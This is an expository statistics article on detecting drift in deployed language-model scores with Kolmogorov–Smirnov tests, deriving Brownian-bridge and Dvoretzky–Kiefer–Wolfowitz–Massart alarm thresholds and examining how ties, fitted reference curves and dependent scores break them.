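# Brownian-bridge confidence bands for detecting drift in deployed model behaviour: distribution-free alarm thresholds and the failure of independence

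## The monitoring problem and what a distribution-free alarm would offer

Drift monitoring checks whether a machine-learning model in service still behaves as it did when its operator accepted it. A deployed language model produces more text than anyone can read, so the operator or an outside auditor usually reduces each output to a number and watches the numbers. They must then tell a real change from the ordinary variation between batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which dates from the 1930s, compares the whole distribution of recent numbers with an earlier one and raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two exceeds a threshold. That threshold is distribution-free, meaning it stays the same whatever continuous distribution the numbers follow, because it is derived from the same random curve, the Brownian bridge, in every case. The test also requires the numbers to be independent,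 but those from successive queries to a deployed model often are not.

Conventional software monitoring tracks response times, error rates and availability, all of which can stay normal while a model's answers get worse. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and call such cases silent failures, in which the service stays up and returns valid responses while accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. The cause can lie in users' prompts, the model itself, the retrieval system, the tools, the user feedback loop or the refusal policy (Xie, 2026, *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*).

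### A running example

For example, an operator might deploy an assistant that answers questions from the public and have a second language model, the judge, grade each answer between 0 and 1. The grade is a *score*, a number computed from one model output. A refusal probability, a length or a log probability would also work. While the assistant behaves acceptably, the operator collects 10,000 scores as the *reference sample*. Afterwards, the operator scores 1,000 answers a day and tests each day's scores, called a *window*, against the reference sample.

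*Drift* means a change over time in the distribution of the scores. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, formalise this by giving each moment its own distribution and saying that a process drifts if two moments picked at random have a positive probability of having different distributions. This definition covers changes in the judge as well as in the assistant, so an alarm on the live scores alone cannot tell which one changed. The judge is often a commercial service too, and *Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a new version or a change of prompt can alter its grading without notice. The paper proposes having the judge repeatedly grade a fixed set of items with frozen human labels. These items do not change with the assistant, so a shift in their grades indicates a change in the judge.

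To compare a window with the reference, the operator uses the *empirical distribution function*: for each value x, the share of the observed scores that are at most x. It climbs from 0 to 1 in steps, one step per score. The *Kolmogorov distance* is the largest vertical gap between two distribution functions,

D = supₓ |Fₘ(x) − Gₙ(x)|,

where Fₘ belongs to the m reference scores, Gₙ to the n scores in the window, and supₓ stands for the largest value over all x. D is 0 when the two functions coincide and 1 when every score in one sample lies below every score in the other.

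Suppose the reference sample held only five scores (0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 and 0.60) and the window also held five (0.05, 0.10, 0.52, 0.88 and 0.95). The two functions compare as follows at a few values of x.

| x | Share of reference at most x | Share of window at most x | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
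| 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

No other x gives a larger gap, so D is 0.4. Whether that is large depends on how often chance alone produces a gap of at least that size. Sorted from smallest to largest, five reference scores and five window scores can interleave in 252 ways, and D depends only on which of these occurs. If nothing has changed and the ten scores are *independent*, meaning that the values of some give no information about the values of the others, all 252 are equally likely. Of these, 220 give a distance of 0.4 or more. Chance would therefore produce such a gap 87% of the time, so the window is no evidence of drift.

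The same count gives alarm thresholds. The *false alarm rate* is the probability of an alarm in one test when nothing has changed. An alarm at distances of 0.8 and above has a false alarm rate of 20/252, or 7.9%, and an alarm only at complete separation has a rate of 2/252, or 0.8%. These rates don't depend on the shape of the score distribution. Whether the scores bunch near 1 or spread evenly, the 252 orders are equally likely as long as no two scores tie. For samples of 10,000 and 1,000, the thresholds come from the Brownian bridge instead of counting.

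### Averages, and shapes nobody knows in advance

Both samples in the toy calculation average 0.50, and the average can also stay the same when scores change at full scale. Suppose the assistant's reference scores are spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, and after an update 80% of answers score 0.85 and the other 20% score 0.10. The average stays at 0.70 while some 200 answers a day become nearly worthless. The Kolmogorov distance between the old and new distributions is 0.8, because every old score is at most 0.8 and only 20% of the new ones are.

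Operators log more than the mean. *MOSS* (2026), a production monitor for search and recommendation systems, records the mean score, the median and the share of cases at or below an alert level after every run, and compares them with earlier runs. The extra summaries would catch the update just described, but each covers a kind of change that somebody foresaw, and each needs its own alarm level. The Kolmogorov distance responds to any change in the distribution. However, *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality measures for medical AI, notes that the test based on this distance typically has lower power, or chance of detecting a real change, than parametric tests, which assume a particular family of distributions.

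To set an alarm level for a summary, an operator needs to know how much it varies on ordinary days, which depends on a distribution the operator rarely knows beforehand. Judges' scores can be distributed very differently even on identical material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several language models graded the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The GPT-OSS judges used much of the scale, while the Qwen3 judges' scores clustered near 10, especially those of the largest model. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026), GPT's marks formed a broad, fairly flat distribution, while those of another model, GLM, peaked at 0% and 90%. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the numerical range also shifted judges' scores systematically, with narrow and displaced ranges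 causing some of the largest deviations.

Fixed cut-offs, such as those used with the Population Stability Index, do not solve this. The index sorts scores into bins and adds up (p − q) log(p/q), where p and q are the two samples' shares in each bin. By convention, a value under 0.10 means little change and one of 0.25 or more calls for action. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calls the index the dominant tool in industry but objects that the cut-offs have no theoretical justification, since their error rates depend on the number of bins, the sample sizes and the distributions. Under the paper's large-sample formula, if the running example uses ten bins, 10,000 reference scores and independent data, an alarm at 0.10 would go off on about 36% of unchanged days with a window of 100 scores. With 1,000 scores, it would almost never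 go off on those days, but it would also miss many real changes. Once calibrated, the index also has a distribution-free threshold, though someone still has to choose the bins.

An operator with 10,000 reference scores knows the distribution well enough to find a threshold for any statistic by simulation. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), a system that monitors a stream of language-model decisions with a windowed Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and two other detectors, sets every alarm level this way, so that at most 5% of streams without a shift raise a false alarm. The advantage of the distribution-free threshold is therefore mostly practical. It needs no new simulation when the judge, the scale or the model changes, and an outside auditor can commit to it publicly before seeing any scores.

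### The alarm as a stopping rule

Xie puts the monitoring problem in the language of sequential statistics. Each completed interaction, consisting of a prompt, a response and any feedback, yields a score Zₜ. The monitor computes a statistic Wₜ from the scores so far, and the alarm time is

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : Wₜ(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b},

the first t at which the statistic exceeds the threshold b. In the simplest model the scores follow one distribution, F₀, before an unknown change time κ and another, F₁, after it. An alarm before κ is false. An alarm after κ is correct but late, by τ − κ. Raising b makes false alarms rarer and lengthens the delay, so the operator has to decide how many of the first to accept in order to shorten the second. Xie regards this simple model as only a starting point for language models, because a user's next prompt may depend on the last answer.

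In the running example, the operator computes Wₜ, the Kolmogorov distance between the day's 1,000 scores and the reference sample, once a day at midnight. This daily window adds to the delay. If traffic is even and an update takes effect at 6 p.m., a quarter of that day's scores come from the new distribution, and the underlying gap is a quarter of its full size. A change that would produce a gap of 0.12 over a whole day produces only 0.03 on the first evening. That may well be below the threshold, in which case no alarm can sound until the next midnight. Slower changes are diluted for longer. In what Hinder and colleagues call gradual drift, old and new behaviour coexist for a while in shifting proportions, and the gap grows only as fast as the share of new behaviour. A shorter window would react sooner, but its empirical distribution function would be noisier and would need a higher threshold.

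### How common the test is

Monitoring software commonly offers the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift* documents an open-source library that uses the test by default for numerical data when the reference sample has at most 1,000 observations. The library raises an alarm when the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed, falls below 0.05. For larger reference samples, such as 10,000 scores, the default is a normalised Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The alarm threshold is then a fixed distance of 0.1 rather than a false alarm rate.

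The alibi-detect library runs the test on each feature separately, and the example in Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* uses the same 0.05. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* lists the test among its built-in measures for drift in a model's inputs and outputs, and lets the user set the threshold. The toolkits DataEval and TrustyAI (*Drift metrics*) also include it. Some users already distrust the textbook threshold. *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (2025) applies the test to a clinical model's predicted probabilities but obtains its p-values by reshuffling the data 1,000 times, arguing that production data rarely meet the ideal conditions. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) notes that detectors that run continuously typically keep default thresholds designed for a single experiment.

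In their review, Naveed and colleagues found that statistical tests and distribution comparisons are used mainly for traditional machine learning, while sources on generative AI rely more on language models as evaluators. The two approaches can be combined, because an evaluator's grades are scores and the test can run on them. There is little evidence that monitoring works in practice with either approach. Of 78 sources that present a method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and only nine report one in live production.

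*The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to audits that send a language model the same prompt many times and count the brands it recommends. The paper describes this test and the Population Stability Index as the standard drift-monitoring stack of language-model tooling, and adopts both. (Żatuchin is affiliated with a company whose commercial product implements the protocol.) The paper's first application covers 15 combinations of prompt and model, with ten answers each, gathered in 36 minutes. The test compared the first five answers with the last five and flagged none of the 15 combinations. It could not have flagged any, because Żatuchin divided the 0.05 level by 15 to allow for 15 tests, which gives about 0.003, and comparing five scores with five cannot give a p-value below 2/252, or about 0.008. On the same data, the Population Stability Index had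 a median of 0.63, far above the conventional level for action.

A longer, more informative series comes from an independent data set in which ChatGPT answered a political questionnaire 100 times under different personas. The test compared the first 50 rounds with the last 50. It flagged none of 180 combinations of persona and politically neutral question, but 16% of those with political questions. Żatuchin interprets this as real change during data collection. The absence of flags on the neutral questions makes this plausible, but there is no record of changes inside the service to confirm it.

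### What the threshold assumes

The textbook threshold has the false alarm rate it states under these conditions:

- The scores in the reference sample are independent of one another, and so are the scores in the window.
- The window is independent of the reference sample.
- All reference scores come from one distribution and, when nothing has changed, all window scores come from that same distribution.
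- The distribution is continuous, so that no two scores tie.
- Both samples are large enough for the Brownian bridge to be a good approximation.
- The operator fixes the score, the window and the threshold before looking at the data, and runs the test once.

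## From the empirical distribution function to an alarm threshold

Suppose that all these conditions hold and, for now, that the operator knows the reference distribution function F exactly rather than estimating it from a sample. The empirical distribution function Fₙ of a day's 1,000 scores will differ from F somewhere even if nothing has changed. For a 5% false alarm rate, the threshold is the distance that the largest difference between Fₙ and F exceeds on 5% of unchanged days. Finding it requires knowing how the whole error curve Fₙ − F behaves, which we can work out by starting with single points.

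### The error at one point and at two

Fix a value x. Each score is at most x with probability F(x), so the number of such scores in the window has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Fₙ(x) is this number divided by n. Its mean is F(x), and its variance is

Var Fₙ(x) = F(x)(1 − F(x))/n.

The variance formula already depends on the scores being independent. The variance of an average of n terms is the sum of their n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n². If the scores are independent, every covariance is zero and only the variances remain, each equal to F(x)(1 − F(x)). A window of 1,000 scores has 999,000 covariances, so even very small ones could add up to a large error in the formula.

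At the median, where F(x) = 0.5, the standard deviation of Fₙ(x) is 0.0158. The binomial distribution is close to normal at this sample size, so Fₙ(x) lies within 0.031 of the true value on 95% of days. An operator who cared only about the share of scores below the old median could set the alarm at 0.031. But the Kolmogorov distance is the largest gap across all x, and it exceeds 0.031 on about 29% of unchanged days.

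How much higher the threshold must be depends on how the errors at different points move together. Take two values x < y and write u = F(x) and v = F(y). A score that is at most x is also at most y, so both events happen together with probability u, whereas two unrelated events would coincide with probability uv. The covariance of the two errors is therefore (u − uv)/n or, whichever of the two points is lower,

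Cov(Fₙ(x), Fₙ(y)) = (min(u,v) − uv)/n.

This gives a correlation of only 0.11 between the 10th and 90th percentiles, but 0.82 between the median and the 60th percentile. If chance puts too many scores below the median on some day, there is about an 80% probability that it also puts too many below the 60th percentile. Watching every x at once is therefore much less demanding than watching infinitely many unrelated quantities, and a threshold moderately above 0.031 is enough.

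### Why the shape of the distribution drops out

The covariance depends on the two points only through u and v. This suggests replacing each score X with U = F(X), the share of the reference distribution at or below X. If 35% of the reference distribution lies at or below 0.72, a score of 0.72 becomes 0.35. When F is continuous, the new values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, because a tenth of all scores fall in the lowest tenth of their distribution, whatever its shape.

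The replacement also keeps the scores in order. As many scores lie at or below x as new values lie at or below F(x), so the gap at x is the same as the gap at u = F(x) after the replacement. Writing Uₙ for the empirical distribution function of the new values,

D = supₓ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| = supᵤ |Uₙ(u) − u|.

The right-hand side does not contain F, so the test is distribution-free. Dudley (2015) proves in *Kolmogorov–Smirnov and Mann–Whitney–Wilcoxon Tests* that this holds exactly for every n. Tied scores tend to make D smaller, so the same threshold produces too few alarms.

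The replacement works only if F does not come from the scores under test. It fails, for example, if an operator fits a normal curve to the day's scores and then tests the same scores against that curve. Cui, Li and Liu (2025), in *Crossing the Kolmogorov–Smirnov Boundary*, simulated this with 100 observations and the usual 5% threshold. When they fixed the normal curve beforehand, 5.1% of 2,000 simulated samples raised a false alarm. When they estimated its mean and variance from the same sample, none did, and for a fitted exponential distribution the rate was 0.7%. Fitting the curve to the sample shrinks the gap between the curve and the empirical distribution function, so with the same threshold the test is also less likely to detect real departures from the fitted family. Simulating new samples from the fitted curve and refitting it to each one brought the false-alarm rates back to 4.4%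 for the normal and 5.2% for the exponential.

### Donsker's theorem and the Brownian bridge

The typical size of the error shrinks like 1/√n, so multiplying by √n keeps it on a constant scale. The rescaled error curve is

αₙ(u) = √n (Uₙ(u) − u).

At every n, the scaled error has mean zero and variance u(1 − u) at each point u, and covariance min(u,v) − uv between points u and v. It is zero at u = 0 and u = 1 because none of the new values lies below 0 and all of them lie below 1. By the multivariate central limit theorem, the errors at any finite set of points approach a joint normal distribution as n grows.

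The Brownian bridge B is the continuous random path on [0,1] with exactly these properties: it is zero at both ends, and its values at any points are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance min(u,v) − uv. One way to construct it is to take Brownian motion W, the path of a particle that starts at zero and wanders with independent normal steps, and to subtract a straight line so that it returns to zero:

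B(u) = W(u) − uW(1).

The covariance of W(u) and W(v) is min(u,v), and subtracting the line takes off uv.

The largest gap can lie anywhere on the curve, so convergence at any finite list of points is not enough to establish its limiting distribution. *Donsker's theorem* states that the entire curve αₙ converges in distribution to B. Any quantity that depends continuously on the curve, such as its largest absolute value, then converges in distribution to the same quantity for B. For large n, √n D therefore behaves like the largest absolute value of a Brownian bridge.

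Kolmogorov had found the limit for the largest gap in 1933 by other means, and Smirnov extended it to two samples in 1939. Feller (1948), in *On the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Limit Theorems for Empirical Distributions*, gave a simpler derivation of both results. Doob (1949), in *Heuristic Approach to the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Theorems*, objected that even such elementary proofs partly hide how natural the results are. He instead replaced the error curve with its Gaussian limit and calculated with that. Donsker showed in 1952 that this replacement is valid.

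### Kolmogorov's series

A counting argument gives the distribution of the bridge's largest absolute value, as a comparison of five reference scores with five window scores illustrates. A path goes through the ten scores from smallest to largest, stepping up by one for each reference score and down by one for each window score. It starts and ends at zero and is a coarse version of a bridge. Its height divided by five is the gap between the two empirical distribution functions, so a distance of 0.4 or more means the path touches +2 or −2.

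To count the paths that touch +2, we reverse every step after the first touch. The path then ends at 4 instead of 0, and every path that ends at 4 arises in this way exactly once. Such a path has seven steps up and three down, so there are 120 of them. By symmetry, 120 paths touch −2. The sum, 240, counts twice every path that touches both levels. Reversing steps twice shows that ten paths touch +2 and later −2, and ten do so in the opposite order. Subtracting these 20 leaves 220 of the 252 possible paths, which gives the 87% chance of a gap this large.

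Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, trace repeated reflections of this kind to Bachelier's work of 1901, and note that Bachelier in effect treated the same distribution in 1912 as a problem about the ruin of gamblers. For two samples of n scores each, the probability that the path touches +k or −k is

(2/C(2n, n)) × [C(2n, n+k) − C(2n, n+2k) + C(2n, n+3k) − …],

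where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. As n grows, with k = λ√(2n), the jth ratio C(2n, n+jk)/C(2n, n) approaches exp(−2j²λ²). The result is Kolmogorov's series for the Brownian bridge:

P(supᵤ |B(u)| ≥ λ) = 2 Σⱼ (−1)^(j−1) exp(−2j²λ²), summed over j = 1, 2, 3, …

The distribution it describes is the *Kolmogorov distribution*. Setting the series equal to 0.05 gives λ = 1.358, and setting it to 0.01 gives λ = 1.628. Dividing these values by √n converts them to distances. For a window of 1,000 scores and a known reference distribution, the 5% threshold is 1.358/√1000 = 0.043, about 1.4 times the 0.031 that would suffice for a single point chosen in advance.

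### A guarantee at every sample size

Donsker's theorem describes the limit, but an actual window is finite. Komlós, Major and Tusnády stated that αₙ and the bridge can be constructed together so that their difference is of order (log n)/√n, and Bretagnolle and Massart supplied explicit constants, which Dudley quotes. With those constants, the bound on the difference at n = 1,000 is more than 2.6, almost twice the alarm threshold of 1.358. The actual approximation is far better, but the bound is too loose to justify the threshold for a window of a thousand scores.

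A separate inequality avoids the limit altogether. Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1956 that the probability of a large gap is at most a constant times exp(−2nε²), without specifying the constant. Massart (1990), in *The Tight Constant in the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequality*, showed that the constant can be 2:

P(supₓ |Fₙ(x) − F(x)| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²) for every n and every ε > 0.

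Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = 1.358/√n.

This is the limiting threshold again, because the right-hand side is the first term of Kolmogorov's series with λ = √n ε, and at λ = 1.358 the second term is smaller than one in a million. This also means the constant cannot be improved, as Dudley (2011) points out in *The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequality with Sharp Constant*, because with a smaller one the inequality would contradict the limit.

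If the scores are independent and the reference distribution is known, an alarm threshold of 1.358/√n keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% for any window size n, however small. This guarantee covers a single test with n fixed in advance. A guarantee that holds for all n simultaneously needs a wider band.

In small samples, the true false-alarm rate is a little below the stated one. For 40 observations, the exact 5% point of √n D is 1.33 instead of 1.358. Dudley's 2015 notes give a corrected threshold for D, 1.358/√n − 0.144/n, fitted to tabulated values. For 1,000 scores, the correction lowers the threshold by only 0.00014, which an operator can ignore.

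Massart's paper also proves a one-sided version. An operator who worries only about scores getting worse can track the largest amount by which Fₙ exceeds F, since a rise in the curve means more low scores. The probability that this amount exceeds ε is at most exp(−2nε²), provided that this bound is at most one half. The 5% threshold is then 1.224/√n, or 0.039 in the running example instead of 0.043. However, the alarm no longer responds to unexpected improvements, some of which may come from a judge that has become lenient. Reeve's *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality* (2024) removes the restriction on the one-sided bound.

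Massart's original proof is long and technical. Reeve's much shorter one uses a continuous-time martingale, a random process whose expected future value always equals its present one. Le Boudec (2026), in *An Elementary Proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart Inequality*, simplified it further with a discrete-time martingale. All three proofs assume independent scores.

Although the inequality is valid at every n, Donsker's theorem is the better guide to what happens when independence fails. The inequality then no longer applies, whereas the derivation of the limit shows which step fails. The covariance min(u,v) − uv comes from individual scores, on the assumption that the covariances between different scores are all zero. If they are not, their sum is added to the formula. The error curve may well still approach a Gaussian curve that is zero at both ends, but that curve is generally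 not a Brownian bridge, and 1.358 is not its 5% point. The change of variable still makes each score uniform, but it cannot remove the dependence between scores.

### With a reference sample

In practice the operator has 10,000 reference scores instead of F, and they carry an error of their own. If the two samples are independent and nothing has changed, the variances of their errors add up:

Var(Fₘ(x) − Gₙ(x)) = (1/m + 1/n) F(x)(1 − F(x)).

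Dividing the difference by √(1/m + 1/n) restores the variance F(x)(1 − F(x)). Each sample's rescaled error approaches a Brownian bridge, and the rescaled difference is a combination of these two independent bridges with weights whose squares sum to one. Such a combination is itself a Brownian bridge. The same series therefore applies, and the 5% threshold becomes

D > 1.358 √(1/n + 1/m).

For n = 1,000 and m = 10,000, the alarm threshold is 0.045. The following table shows the thresholds of the running example at several false alarm rates.

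| False alarm rate | Point of the Kolmogorov distribution | Threshold, reference distribution known | Threshold, 10,000 reference scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.224 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| 5% | 1.358 | 0.043 | 0.045 |
| 1% | 1.628 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| 0.1% | 1.949 | 0.062 | 0.065 |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from one in 20 tests to one in 1,000 raises the threshold by less than half. The size of the smaller sample matters more. With only 1,000 reference scores, the 5% threshold would be 0.061, and with 100,000 it would still be 0.043 because the window's sampling error remains. If the operator tested every 100 answers to react sooner, the threshold would rise to 0.136.

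After the 6 p.m. update described earlier, the first evening's true gap of 0.03 is below the threshold of 0.045, but the observed gap can still exceed the threshold by chance. If the true gap is largest near the median, the observed gap there has a standard deviation of about 0.017 and a roughly 18% probability of exceeding 0.045. An alarm is almost certain the following day, when the true gap reaches the full 0.12.

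### How exact the two-sample threshold is

One would like a version of Massart's inequality for two samples, with n replaced by mn/(m + n):

P(D ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε² mn/(m + n)).

It is not true in general. Wei and Dudley found that, for samples of equal size, it holds if and only if each sample has at least 458 scores. Below that the violations are small, and replacing the 2 by 2.169 is enough to correct them for equal samples of four or more scores. *Finite sampling inequalities* (Greene and Wellner, 2015) instead multiplies the exponent by (N − 1)/N, where N is the total number of scores in both samples. The resulting inequality holds for equal samples of any size, and for two samples of 100 it raises the threshold by only 0.25%.

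For unequal samples, the evidence is mostly computational. Wei and Dudley checked every pair of different sizes up to 200 and found violations only for the three pairs in which neither sample has more than three scores. They also checked pairs where one sample was twice as large as the other, up to 300 and 600 scores, and found that the inequality held. They conjecture that it holds for all larger unequal pairs. A reference of 10,000 and a window of 1,000 lie outside the range they checked, so in the running example the finite-sample guarantee behind 0.045 depends on this conjecture. The conjecture is plausible because, for unequal sizes between 101 and 200, the bound was always at least 5% larger than the exact probability.

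*One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) proves a weaker bound for samples of any two sizes. In the running example, it guarantees a false alarm rate of at most 5% with a threshold of about 0.051. An auditor who needs a proven guarantee could use that value, but would miss some changes that a threshold of 0.045 would detect.

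A better option is to compute the exact false alarm rate by counting orders, as for the ten scores of the small example. Counting those that stay below the threshold δ takes only a simple recursion, which Cui and colleagues set out for arbitrary sample sizes. Let Bᵢⱼ be the number of ways in which the lowest i + j scores can consist of i window scores and j reference scores without the gap ever having reached δ. If |i/n − j/m| is δ or more, Bᵢⱼ is zero. Otherwise,

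Bᵢⱼ = Bᵢ₋₁,ⱼ + Bᵢ,ⱼ₋₁,

since the last of these scores came either from the window or from the reference sample. The recursion starts from B₀₀ = 1. The final count, Bₙₘ, divided by the number of all orders, is the probability of no alarm. The running example requires about ten million additions, which is a small job for a computer.

For samples of 100 and 80, Cui and colleagues calculate a 50.6% chance of a distance of at least 0.12, whereas Kolmogorov's series gives 54.4%. Software may not use the exact method. According to Dudley's 2015 notes, the test in R computed exact p-values only when the product of the two sample sizes was below 10,000. In the running example, that product is ten million.

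When two samples are small and equal in size, few p-values are possible. With 20 scores in each, the distance between them can only be a multiple of 1/20. The largest possible p-value below 5% is 3.35% and the next is 8.11%, so a test at the 5% level actually has a false alarm rate of 3.35%. With samples of 19 and 20 scores, the possible distances are much closer together, and one threshold has a false alarm rate of 5.03%. With 1,000 and 10,000 scores, the possible distances are only 0.0001 apart and the problem disappears.

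An operator can also reshuffle the pooled scores many times, split them into groups of 1,000 and 10,000 each time, and compare the observed distance with the distances between the reshuffled groups. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) recommends this permutation test because it is exact, whereas Smirnov's limit can be a poor approximation in finite samples. Both the recursion and the reshuffling assume that all orders are equally likely, so neither is reliable when successive scores are dependent.

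### Where the two distributions differ

The operator can also use Massart's inequality to find where the distribution function has changed, because the inequality bounds the error at all points simultaneously. Let G be the true distribution function of the day's scores, whether or not it has drifted. With a known reference F, the inequality applied to G implies that, with probability at least 95%, the band Gₙ(x) ± 0.043 contains G(x) for every x. Wherever F lies outside this band, the operator can conclude that F and G differ.

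With a reference sample, the band has to surround the difference between the two observed curves and remain valid when the true curves differ. Most two-sample results assume the true curves are equal, but Underwood and Paillusson drop this assumption. Although they state their inequality only for the largest gap, their proof bounds a quantity that also limits the error of the observed difference at each x. In the running example, a band of ±0.051 around the observed difference therefore contains the true difference everywhere with at least 95% probability. They note that a tighter inequality may be possible.

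Suppose that one day's scores compare with the reference sample as follows.

| x | Share of reference at most x | Share of window at most x | Difference | Range for the true difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.021 to 0.081 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.019 to 0.121 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.04 | −0.011 to 0.091 |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.01 | −0.041 to 0.061 |

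If the largest gap is 0.07, the alarm goes off because the gap exceeds the threshold of 0.045. The range at 0.50 lies entirely above zero, so the share of answers graded 0.50 or lower has risen by between 19 and 121 per thousand. At the other three values, the data are compatible with no change. The operator may choose 0.50 after seeing the scores because the ranges hold for all x at once. If the operator had chosen 0.50 beforehand, an ordinary interval for that one share would have been about half as wide.

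The gap between the two curves may be largest at a grade that no answers moved to or from. If an update lowers 12% of the grades from about 0.9 to about 0.4, the curves separate at about 0.4, stay 0.12 apart until about 0.9 and then rejoin. Sampling noise determines where the observed gap peaks between those values, and the peak may well be at 0.6, where nothing has changed. The operator can find the affected answers by locating where the gap opens and closes and reading some of the outputs with grades near those values.

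## Which scores and which shifts the band can handle

The threshold of 0.045 in the running example requires independent scores that do not tie, a reference that is not a curve fitted to data, and a single number for each output. Even when these conditions hold, the alarm is much more sensitive to changes in the middle of the score distribution than to changes at its ends, where the scores of rare harmful answers usually lie. The calculations below assume independence.

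### Scores that tie

Many judges give whole grades from 1 to 5, and some scores are simply yes or no, such as whether the assistant refused. The distribution function of such a score climbs in a few large jumps, so there are only a few levels at which two of these functions can differ. Dimitrova, Kaishev and Tan (2020), in *Computing the Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distribution*, give the limit for this case. If the score has k possible values and uⱼ is the share of scores at or below the jth of them, the scaled distance behaves like

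max(|B(u₁)|, |B(u₂)|, …, |B(uₖ₋₁)|),

the largest absolute value of the Brownian bridge at k − 1 points. The threshold of 1.358 allows for excursions anywhere on the bridge. At a handful of points excursions are rarer, so the test is too cautious.

A yes/no score leaves only one point of the bridge to check. If the assistant refuses half of all requests, that point is u = 0.5, where the bridge is normal with standard deviation 0.5. It exceeds 1.358 (2.716 standard deviations) in either direction 0.7% of the time, so an operator who intended a 5% false alarm rate will miss more changes. If the refusal rate rose from 50% to 54%, a day's window would set off the alarm 38% of the time. The correct 5% threshold for this score is 0.0325 instead of 0.045, and it would raise that figure to 67%. With a refusal rate of 10%, the textbook threshold has a false alarm rate of about six in a million.

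With five grades, the cumulative distributions can differ at only four points. If all five grades are equally common, the false alarm rate is about 1.1% instead of the nominal 5%. Judges often favour the top of the scale, which lowers the rate further. With shares of 2%, 3%, 5%, 20% and 70% from the lowest grade to the highest, it is about 0.3%, and the threshold that would give 5% is 0.030.

A score can also be partly continuous, as when a judge gives many answers exactly 0 or 1 and the rest something in between. Dimitrova, Kaishev and Tan work through a distribution with half its mass at the lowest value and a fifth at the highest. For 25 observations and a distance of 0.25, the exact p-value is 0.045, but the formula for continuous data gives 0.074, which is too high to trigger an alarm. The discrepancy does not shrink as the sample grows.

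The correct threshold now depends on how common each grade is, so it is no longer distribution-free. The permutation test, which reshuffles the pooled scores, remains valid with ties and does not require knowing how common each grade is. For a yes/no score, it is essentially Fisher's exact test for comparing two proportions. Dimitrova, Jia and Kaishev (2026), in *Efficient exact calculation of p-values*, compute the result without random reshuffling. They use the same kind of recursion as for continuous scores, but compare the gap with the threshold only after adding all scores that share a value. Their R function KS2sample handles samples totalling 100,000 scores and gives at least 14 correct digits. An outside auditor can still commit in advance to this procedure and a false alarm rate, but no longer to a fixed distance.

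Breaking ties at random would also restore the 5% rate, but some alarms would then depend on chance. If the judge's probabilities for each grade are available, using the expected grade as the score is a better way to avoid ties.

Reshuffling corrects only for ties. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) describes a radiation monitor that sorts energies into bins, which produces many ties. In simulations without any added source, 5% of the p-values fell below 0.067, so the researchers used 0.067 as their alarm level. Ties make small p-values rarer, but when the researchers pooled measurements over larger areas, nearly 12% of p-values fell below 0.05, and reshuffling increased this bias. The measurements in the larger areas cannot have been exchangeable, because a permutation test is exact whenever reordering the observations leaves their joint distribution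 unchanged.

### A reference curve fitted to data

Some operators may want to replace the reference sample with a smooth curve, such as a normal or beta distribution. If they fit the curve to the scores under test, the false alarm rate collapses, as the simulations of Cui and colleagues showed. The reason appears when one splits the error into two parts. Let F_θ be the true curve with parameters θ, and let θ̂ be their estimate. In large samples,

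√n (Fₙ(x) − F_θ̂(x)) ≈ √n (Fₙ(x) − F_θ(x)) − (∂F_θ(x)/∂θ) · √n (θ̂ − θ).

The first term on the right approaches the Brownian bridge. The second is of the same size and is correlated with the first, because a sample with too many low scores also shifts the fitted curve towards low scores. Durbin (1973), in *Weak Convergence of the Sample Distribution Function when Parameters are Estimated*, proved that the difference converges to a Gaussian process, which in general is not a Brownian bridge. For a normal curve with fitted mean and variance, the limiting process has variance 1/4 − 1/(2π) = 0.091 at the median, compared with 0.25 for the Brownian bridge.

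Lilliefors tabulated corrected thresholds for the normal curve in 1967. In large samples the 5% threshold is about 0.9/√n, two thirds of the usual 1.358/√n. The correction for a normal curve is the same whatever its mean and variance. For a beta distribution, a natural choice for grades between 0 and 1, the correction depends on the unknown parameters, so no single table covers every case.

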